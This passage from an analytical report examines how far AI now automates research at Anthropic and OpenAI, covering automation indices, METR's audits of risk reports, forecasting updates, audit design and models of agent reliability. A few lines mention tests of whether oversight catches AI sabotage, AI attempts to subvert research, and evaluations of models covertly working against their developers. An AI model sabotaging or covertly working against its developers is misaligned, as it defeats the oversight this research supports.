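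This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities, but tokens are a poor measure of planning. A choice between twenty possible experiments can be stated in one sentence, while the code for one of them may run to thousands of lines. AI could make a large share of the decisions and planning would still be a small share of the tokens, so it would be better to count decisions.

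Requests for technical help give more convincing evidence of the work that AI has taken over. Researchers at OpenAI are posting fewer of them in one of the main internal help channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has received them instead. One team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. Agents have clearly replaced some human labour here, although only in troubleshooting.

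Epoch AI also rates how far AI has automated each task, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Level | Name | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps occasionally with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
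| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic borrowed this scale for its R&D Automation Index, which it introduced in September 2026 and plans to update regularly. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the starting point at 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so roughly two-thirds was at level 3.

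In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The index clearly indicates who does the work, but it doesn't measure how fast the work gets done.

Anthropic produced the ratings by having its own models review internal work records such as Slack messages. A new model that grades more generously than the last would raise the index even if nothing else changed. Anthropic could check for this by asking people to rate a random sample of old and new records without telling them the dates.

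AI's share of all work can also rise because AI does extra work that nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose AI leads one of 100 units of research. If it then leads another 34 units of extra tidying up, its share goes from 1% to 26%, while the other 99 units proceed as before. Epoch AI mentions a deeper difficulty, that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over to start an intelligence explosion. Future systems may not need some of the tasks human researchers do now, such as writing memos, and may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research.

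### How often AI succeeds

OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI to judge whether their agents succeed at the tasks employees give them. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long they would take a person and found that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, although over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which are probably the messier ones. Anthropic has Claude read each session and counts a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months before.

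Employees choose which tasks to hand over, so this rate can change while the model stays the same. It rises as they learn what Claude is good at and falls if they start to trust it with harder problems. A fixed test avoids this. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher takes four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

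That is a large improvement at one kind of work, but Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was, and that real training runs won't speed up nearly as much. The task also fixes the goal and the score in advance, while researchers spend much of their time working out what the goal should be.

In Anthropic's most ambitious trial, Claude-powered agents carried out a complete research project, looking for a way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Success was measured as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, the worst and best results expected. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had picked the problem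 and written the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so the agents' near-perfect score brought little improvement to the company's real models. Any task score can overstate practical progress in this way.

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It searched real sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It gave models each session up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

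There were 129 such moments, so the 64% has a margin of sampling error of about 8 points either way. The choice of moments matters more, because the researcher had done badly in all of them. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If one in ten of a researcher's decisions were poor and the rest strong, a model with these win rates would beat the researcher about 24% of the time. The 64% is therefore no evidence that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, though the rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence that its judgement is improving.

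### What employees think they gain

The fourfold uplift used in the previous section's calculations comes from a March 2026 poll in which Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work like the 800 fixes.

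Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, question detail and framing. People can also get worse at judging how much AI helps them over time, since someone who hasn't written code by hand for five months has to guess how long it would take.

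Even an accurate answer would describe only a person's own output, and other things now slow research down. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown, and that its employees now come up with far more ideas than it can pursue.

### Whether the models are improving faster

Progress shows up most directly in finished models. METR (2026) separates evidence about what AI puts into research from evidence about what the research produces, and notes that evidence about what it produces always comes late because the gains must first appear in a finished model.

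Anthropic tracks its models' progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that the index relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its common form, the score that a model should get on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores climb as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The fitting procedure looks for the values of C, D and s that best match all the known results. This puts models that took different tests on one scale, provided that enough of the tests overlap. But if a new model gets nearly full marks on most tests, its position depends on the few hard ones that are left. According to hugobowne's *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's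 version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own, and has too little overlap with Epoch AI's public version for the scores to be comparable.

An acceleration appears in such an index as a steeper slope. Anthropic's researchers credited Mythos Preview with quadrupling their output, but when the company assessed the model, it concluded that AI had not caused a sustained twofold acceleration.

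Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend, so it matters whether the acceleration is sustained. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the size of the jump in its title, which is more than a fourfold acceleration over those two months. If the other ten months of the year had gone at the normal pace, the year would have had 18 months of progress, an acceleration of only 1.5 times. The article attributes much of the jump to larger or better pretraining, the long first stage of training, and suggests that Anthropic may also be optimising for its internal benchmarks. In either case, the next models could fall back towards the old trend. Todd took a similar view in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* in May 2026. He thought an upward curve in benchmark results would be the clearest signal, but that researchers had probably not become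 productive enough to cause a large one.

A newer estimate, from METR's study of Anthropic between August and October 2026, is higher. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's finding that, on Anthropic's index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would make AI's contribution about 1.7-fold. AI may or may not have doubled the pace by now, but it is much closer to doing so than it looked in the spring.

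In informal Slack polls that October, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. This is more consistent with a 1.7-fold contribution than it appears. If staff are only a third of research effort, as in the previous section's calculation, a twelvefold gain in their output raises the total only 2.3-fold. Forecasters who use staff estimates directly as the speed of AI progress will therefore greatly overestimate it, even if every employee answers correctly.

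### What companies could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. The metrics are meant to show how much research AI does, whether it speeds up progress, and whether people can still check the work.

| Source of data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; compute needed for a fixed level of performance |
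| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Work records | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| The organisation | Number and performance of researchers; how compute is divided; compute as a share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

Several of these measures would fill gaps in the published figures. For one of them, a company would add a short questionnaire to its existing sign-off for high-stakes decisions, such as approving a large training run. Staff would record whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted without much change. This counts decisions rather than tokens, so it would reveal AI planning that OpenAI's breakdown can't. But companies are likely to consider the answers very sensitive, and staff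 may understate AI's role to protect their own reputations.

Tracking defects would make code counts more informative. A company would take random samples of AI-generated code and analyses, and record how many had faults, how serious the faults were, when someone found them and how closely a person had reviewed the work. Eight times as much code would mean a lot more if the defect rate held steady at the same level of review.

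Time-tracking software could sort what is on researchers' screens into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. Chan and colleagues would regard a large shift from doing research to directing AI as strong evidence of automation, though the software would miss thinking done away from the screen.

The compute needed to reach a fixed score measures progress itself, and companies could estimate it partly from training runs they have already done. It does not identify the cause of a gain, which could be AI, better data or larger training runs. It also does not track the best available score, which could stay at 75% while the compute needed to reach 50% fell every year.

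Headcount is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Fewer researchers would suggest more automation, but people can become more valuable just before full automation if they do the work AI can't. The October study of Anthropic's workforce found that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires between January 2025 and June 2026, while its technical teams kept growing. As iXBT notes, the company was also expanding fast and changing its structure, so the study can't establish that AI was the only cause.

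Chan and colleagues think the metrics work best together, and that companies could share the sensitive ones confidentially with auditors or governments. Anthropic has begun to publish part of one metric. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the company's compute for AI research, and about 12% of its compute for AI-driven research.

### Which changes should move a forecast

The forecaster from the first section, who starts at 20%, could write down what she expects to see over the next two years. The chances below are rough judgements, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

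| Observation within two years | Chance if a self-sustaining acceleration is coming | Chance if it is not | Forecast if it appears | Forecast if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hours per human hour double | 97% | 93% | 21% | 10% |
| AI leads over half of a company's research | 90% | 65% | 26% | 7% |
| AI doubles the rate of progress for a full year | 80% | 40% | 33% | 8% |
| AI's choices match researchers' on a random sample of decisions | 55% | 20% | 41% | 12% |
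| AI's contribution to the rate of progress grows over three successive generations | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |

More agent hours, more merged code, bigger inference bills and a further gain on the training-code test should barely raise a forecast, because nearly everyone already expects them. These figures are more useful if they stop rising, but a forecaster would first have to find out why. For example, use of the newest models in OpenAI's training experiments dropped sharply in the summer of 2026 because of new security restrictions, and much of the compute moved to other models.

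The share of research that AI leads deserves a little more weight, particularly if Anthropic breaks it down by type of task. A rise in the share of deciding and designing that AI leads would be new and would justify a larger change than the table gives, whereas a rise in the overall share from 26% to 50% that came entirely from code and monitoring would continue a familiar trend.

A full year of doubled progress would be only moderately informative. METR's estimate is already close to that, and feedback too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace while companies keep adding people and chips. Self-sustaining feedback would be easier to identify by checking whether AI's contribution keeps growing from one generation to the next, after subtracting the effect of compute and hiring. If that contribution rose from 1.7-fold to 2.5-fold to 4-fold, forecasters should raise their forecasts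 a lot. If it stayed near 1.7-fold while agent hours and merged code kept multiplying, they should lower them.

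## What outside audits can confirm

In an audit, an outside party with access to the underlying records checks a developer's claims. Forecasters should adjust their forecasts more for an audited figure than for the same figure from the developer, because the developer decides what to count and when to publish, and often grades its own results.

Suppose a company could define "twice as fast" in three reasonable ways. Under each definition, a doubling has the chances used in the first section's example, 60% if a self-sustaining acceleration is coming and 20% if it is not. If the three results are independent and the company announces any doubling it finds, it will announce one 94% of the time if an acceleration is coming and 49% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio drops from 3 to 1.9, so the announcement should raise a 20% forecast to 32% rather than 43%. If an auditor fixes one definition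 before seeing the data, a doubling under that definition should raise the forecast to the full 43%. The audit therefore helps even if every number the company published was correct.

Auditors can also choose projects from a complete list instead of accepting the ones a company shows them. They can replace graders that aren't independent of the company, such as the Anthropic models that rated how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads.

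Companies can have reasons to understate their progress as well as to exaggerate it. Fast research attracts investors, but Anthropic has also set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have much stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development by then. This gives it a reason to conclude that it hasn't reached the threshold, so an audit could raise a forecast by finding that the company understated its progress.

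### The February 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The company used the automation of AI research as an early indicator for other fields. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

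METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had given a small METR team a confidential supplement containing the survey questions, an internal review of the Risk Report and some results from its monitoring for faster progress. The team could also question Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. With this access, METR could check Anthropic's argument much more thoroughly than it could check the company's research records.

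The survey's main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". This answer covered both a 1% chance and a 45% chance, so even if every respondent chose it, the risk could still be substantial.

Five of the 16 employees first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of these conversations. It also noted that people may give safer-sounding answers in a conversation than in a survey. Because Anthropic contacted only the employees with alarming answers, the procedure could correct misreadings that raised answers but not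 those that lowered them.

The survey's wording may have pushed answers the same way. Its title named ASL-4, the safety level the survey was meant to help rule in or out, and its key table asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR was also sceptical that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, because of its earlier randomised trials with software developers.

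METR's most important objection for forecasters would apply even if the survey were perfect. Anthropic had treated the absence of full automation as enough to keep the risk low. METR replied that AI progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Whether AI can replace an entry-level researcher is therefore a poor test of whether research is accelerating.

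METR's original review criticised Anthropic for counting a missing answer as a negative one. One of the five employees had never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. After the follow-ups, fifteen answers were below 50% and one was missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct the error, so it dropped that criticism and a minor one from the updated review. It kept its criticisms of the survey's design and of the missing step in the argument.

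METR agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review. A critical review published under those terms is fairly credible, because the company had a reason to block it. A favourable one would deserve more caution. However, Anthropic let METR announce that a review was under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed if none appeared.

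### Eleven weeks with internal data

By August 2026 Anthropic was making a different claim in its new Risk Report, which said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR used figures in the confidential version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

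The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but a reader of the public sentence could reasonably have thought the figure was 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, and considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

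Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not. METR's review came out of a larger project that Anthropic had invited METR to join.

That project produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the previous section's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the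 data included training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on agents, and records linking progress to particular staff.

METR's access to unreleased models changed its estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw three such models, whose training finished between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had already published because it included newer models. Outsiders with only released models could still have argued that there had been a single jump in the spring and no lasting change of pace.

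The estimate is less certain than its 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

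The cause is harder to establish than the pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but this is a very uncertain judgement. If that share is applied to METR's range of 1.3 to 3, AI's own contribution would be between 1.2-fold and 2.6-fold.

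Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that judgement. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement let Anthropic redact anything non-public, and let METR disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

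Forecasters should therefore give more weight to METR's estimate of the pace than to its estimate of AI's share. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible readings, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it. However, by thezvi's account, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read one into ambiguous records.

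For OpenAI, the nearest equivalent is a set of figures the company published itself. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports how well successive models predict text held back from training, mostly the company's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, and lower is better. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8, with a steep improvement in 2026. OpenAI attributes the recent gains mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part to automation.

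This differs from METR's conclusion about Anthropic, but the two companies may really differ, and log-perplexity covers only pretraining. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that log-perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. An auditor could repeat the measurement on text OpenAI had not chosen. The auditor would also need each model's training compute, because a lower log-perplexity can come from a better method or just a bigger training run.

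### What an auditor would request

Training compute is one of several items on a list of data requests that Cunningham and colleagues drew up for AI companies.

| Request | What outsiders have now | What it would help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending on staff, experiments and inference | Rough headcounts, an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments, and almost nothing on inference | How fast total research effort is growing |
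| Training compute of each model since 2024 | Uncertain estimates | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing |
| Share of technical advances produced by AI | Isolated examples | How much AI contributes by itself |
| Randomised comparisons | Staff reports of 1.4-fold to fourfold gains | Whether better AI causes faster research |

The spending shares determine how much each input's growth contributes to growth in research effort. In a hypothetical example, staff grow 2.5-fold a year, experimental compute 3.3-fold and inference for research tenfold. If the company spends 30% on staff, 60% on experiments and 10% on inference, its research effort grows 3.4-fold a year. If the shares are 20%, 50% and 30%, it grows 4.4-fold. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the return to research is 0.90 under the first budget and 0.75 under the second.

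The inference share also affects the strength of the feedback. If γ is 0.3, its highest estimate, the feedback product would be 0.18 under the first budget and 0.44 under the second.

Randomised comparisons are the most expensive request. Ideally, a company would give research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and measure how much progress each team made. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying only the amount of AI labour, which costs less. Their cheapest substitute is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers would be guessing, but about a decision they make regularly, so this is better than asking someone how fast they would work without AI.

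### How an audit could work

Nobody has yet carried out an audit that combines these requests, but it would need little more access than METR had in the autumn.

Before opening the records, the auditor would define the earlier period used for comparison, the measure of progress, and what it means for AI to lead a project. METR's spread from 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much such choices matter. The auditor should also decide in advance how to describe a result near a threshold, so that 1.97 is not reported as "not yet by a factor of 2".

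Next, the auditor would draw a random sample from a complete list of research projects, including abandoned ones. If the company supplied only finished projects, the count could miss AI's failures. A sample of 100 projects would be large enough to detect big changes. If AI led 26 of the 100, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, and a sample of 400 would cut it to about 4.

For each project, the auditor would use agent transcripts, code histories and experiment records to trace who proposed the idea, who approved the compute and who caught the mistakes. Two graders who did not know the date or the AI model would rate each project separately, and the auditor would report how often they agreed. Interviews could recover ideas that came up in conversation. The auditor should weight each advance by the compute it saves. Otherwise, a hundred minor fixes will count for more than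 one new training method.

The comparison with work done without AI is the hardest part. Staff are unlikely to give up AI for a long project, so the company could randomly assign shorter projects to use its newest model, an older one or none. If similar projects commonly take between half and twice the typical time, a trial would need about 16 projects in each group to have a good chance of detecting a twofold gain in speed, but about 230 to detect a 20% gain. The trial could still overstate the gain for the whole company, because teams that work faster also use up compute that other teams need. The auditor would have to compare the result with the company's overall rate of progress.

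Finally, the auditor would publish the estimate with its sampling error, the range of estimates from other reasonable methods, and a list of the evidence withheld. Companies could protect some secrets by releasing growth rates and shares instead of amounts. For example, a competitor who learned that inference rose from 10% to 30% of a research budget wouldn't learn from this which experiments to run.

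### Audit promises and laws

Most existing commitments are about safety. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Later that month, six companies signed the White House accord. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they agreed to monitor their systems' capabilities and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and a company could meet the commitment to an independent assessment without letting anyone measure how much AI has sped up its research.

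Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, the kind of commercial tie that a group of evaluators had warned against in an open letter.

METR's arrangement is stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in limited areas such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. In the acceleration study, it could remove anything non-public. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six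 METR researchers employee-level access* describes this as the highest of three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest still need permission to publish. METR's task is to assess risks, incidents and safety practices, so it would measure research speed again only if it treated acceleration as one of those risks.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. None of the four will check OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern or measure how fast its research is accelerating. thezvi argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge because they are short pilots, give the evaluators no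 access to Slack and limit whom they can talk to.

Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits, and California's AB 1405 deals with a registry of auditors. A registry can help forecasters judge which auditors are qualified and independent, but an audit of safety procedures will not produce a figure for research speed unless the law or the contract requires one.

### Findings that would change a forecast

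An audit that confirms what people already believe can't change their forecasts much. In the previous section, the forecaster's probability of a self-sustaining acceleration was 33% if AI doubled the rate of progress for a full year and 8% if it did not. Suppose she is now 70% sure, based on the companies' own figures, that the doubling has happened, which puts her forecast at 26%. An audit that settled the question would raise her forecast by 7 points if it confirmed the doubling, or lower it by 18 if it ruled the doubling out. METR's assessment did not settle the question, because its range for AI's contribution includes values well below and well above a doubling.

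A forecaster should raise her estimate much more if repeated audits found AI's contribution growing. McCandlish reads METR's report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. It would be a clear change if an auditor's next sample showed AI proposing and testing several of the most valuable new training methods, with people only approving them. A rise in AI's share of the compute saved from 10% to 25% to 50% over three generations would be stronger evidence still, provided that growth in staff and compute couldn't explain the faster progress. So would randomised comparisons in which whole teams gained more than 15% for each point on the capabilities index.

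Her forecast should fall if the 1.9 shrank towards 1.1 when auditors used a longer comparison period or tests that Anthropic had never seen. It should also fall if the audit traced most of the speed-up to a single improvement in data or training that the company could not repeat. AI might also turn out to lead half of all projects but hardly any of those that saved much compute. The share of research led by AI could then keep rising for years without much effect on the pace of progress.

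## Reliability on messy work that lasts days

A research project at an AI company can take weeks, and one unnoticed mistake on the second day can ruin the rest. If agents often make such mistakes, people have to keep checking on them, and the number of people limits how much research the agents can do. If each agent needs 15 minutes of someone's attention a day, one person can supervise at most 32 agents in an eight-hour day. If only one agent in ten needs that attention, the same person can supervise 320.

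### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of the length of task an AI agent can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software and reasoning tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. The time a task took people was a good predictor of whether agents would succeed. Agents at the time almost always completed tasks that took people under four minutes, but rarely completed those that took over four hours. METR suggested that agents struggled more with stringing many actions together than with single steps.

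According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. One way to write it is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is how long the task takes a skilled person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives 80%. Both horizons are amounts of human work. An agent might finish a 16-hour task in one hour, and a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can run for 16 hours without going wrong.

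Researchers can estimate a model's 50% horizon with far fewer attempts than its 99% horizon. But a worker who failed at half of their assignments would need a colleague to check all of them. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only 3 hours 6 minutes.

If the first figure is exactly 16 hours, the curve through both points gives about 70 minutes at 90% reliability, 30 minutes at 95% and 4 minutes at 99%. METR did not measure these values, and they depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Even so, a company that needed an agent to be right 95% of the time probably could not have trusted Mythos Preview with two days of work.

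### Two models of failure

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every hour of a task. If half of its runs succeed at tasks of one length, a quarter should succeed at tasks twice as long. The 80% horizon should then be 0.32 of the 50% horizon, because 0.5 raised to the power 0.32 is 0.8. For Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon would be a little over five hours, well above METR's figure.

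Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It lets the failure rate fall as a run goes on:

chance of success = 0.5^((t ÷ h)^κ)

If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's theory. If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading AI models, which put the 80% horizon at 0.15 to 0.28 of the 50% horizon. Mythos Preview's ratio of 0.19 is inside that range. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours for the model, which would also put the ratio inside the range. However, METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, which is too wide for this one model's results to show which of the two theories is right.

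The table compares the two models with METR's curve for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The last two columns use values of κ and β that roughly reproduce Mythos Preview's 80% horizon.

| Length of task for a person | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (κ = 0.7) | METR's type of curve (β = 0.84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 91% | 91% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 77% | 76% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
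| 40 hours | 18% | 27% | 32% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 3% | 13% |

For the same 50% horizon, a failure rate that falls as a task goes on means less success on short tasks but more on very long ones. The last two columns are almost identical up to 16 hours but differ fourfold at 160 hours, so results on tasks lasting a day or two are little help in predicting success on projects lasting a month. A low ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon can also accompany more success on very long tasks. Hamilton's estimate of κ for people is about 0.37. At that value, someone with the same 16-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of only 45 minutes, but would finish a month-long task about 20% of the time.

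OpenAI's internal data allow another rough test of whether agents fail at a constant rate over the course of a task. If they did, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. Squaring 46% gives only 21%. In March the success rates were 23% and 13%, and squaring 23% gives 5%. Both comparisons favour a failure rate that falls as a task goes on.

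But a falling failure rate need not mean that agents get better as they work. Suppose that each hour an agent fails in 2% of its remaining runs on tasks that suit it and 20% of those on tasks that don't. If it starts with equal numbers of each, 11% of all runs fail in the first hour. After ten hours, most of the runs on unsuitable tasks have failed, so only about 4% of the surviving runs fail in the next hour, even though the agent hasn't improved. The cause of the failures matters because trying again helps if they are bad luck but does little if the task is beyond the agent.

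### Checking as a substitute for reliability

If a 40-hour project has eight stages and all of them have to be right, an agent that is 80% reliable on each stage will succeed 17% of the time (0.8^8). To succeed 90% of the time, it would have to be 98.7% reliable on each stage.

Adding a checker who catches 90% of failures and gives the agent one more try raises the project's success rate to 63%, although the agent itself is no better. Out of 100 stages, the agent gets 80 right the first time. The checker catches 18 of the 20 failures, and the agent gets about 14 of those right on the second try, which makes each stage 94.4% reliable.

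| Arrangement | Reliability of each stage | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 80% | 17% |
| Checker catches 90% of failures, one retry | 94.4% | 63% |
| Checker catches every failure, one retry | 96% | 72% |
| Checker catches 90% of failures, unlimited retries | 97.6% | 82% |
| Checker catches half of failures, one retry | 88% | 36% |
| Checker catches 90% of failures, one retry, but the agent would repeat half of its failures every time | 88% | 36% |

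Unlimited retries raise the chance of success only to 82%, because the checker misses the remaining failures. To reach 90%, the checker would have to catch about 95% of failures. These figures also assume the checker never rejects good work.

Some projects need no checks along the way because a quick test at the end shows whether the result is good. Making a training program run faster is one example. A company can start many agents on it, time the results and keep the fastest one that passes the tests. An agent that completes a project 17% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 84% of the time. Such projects are the best argument against treating reliability as a barrier to self-improvement, since a company with enough chips can run many attempts and discard the failures.

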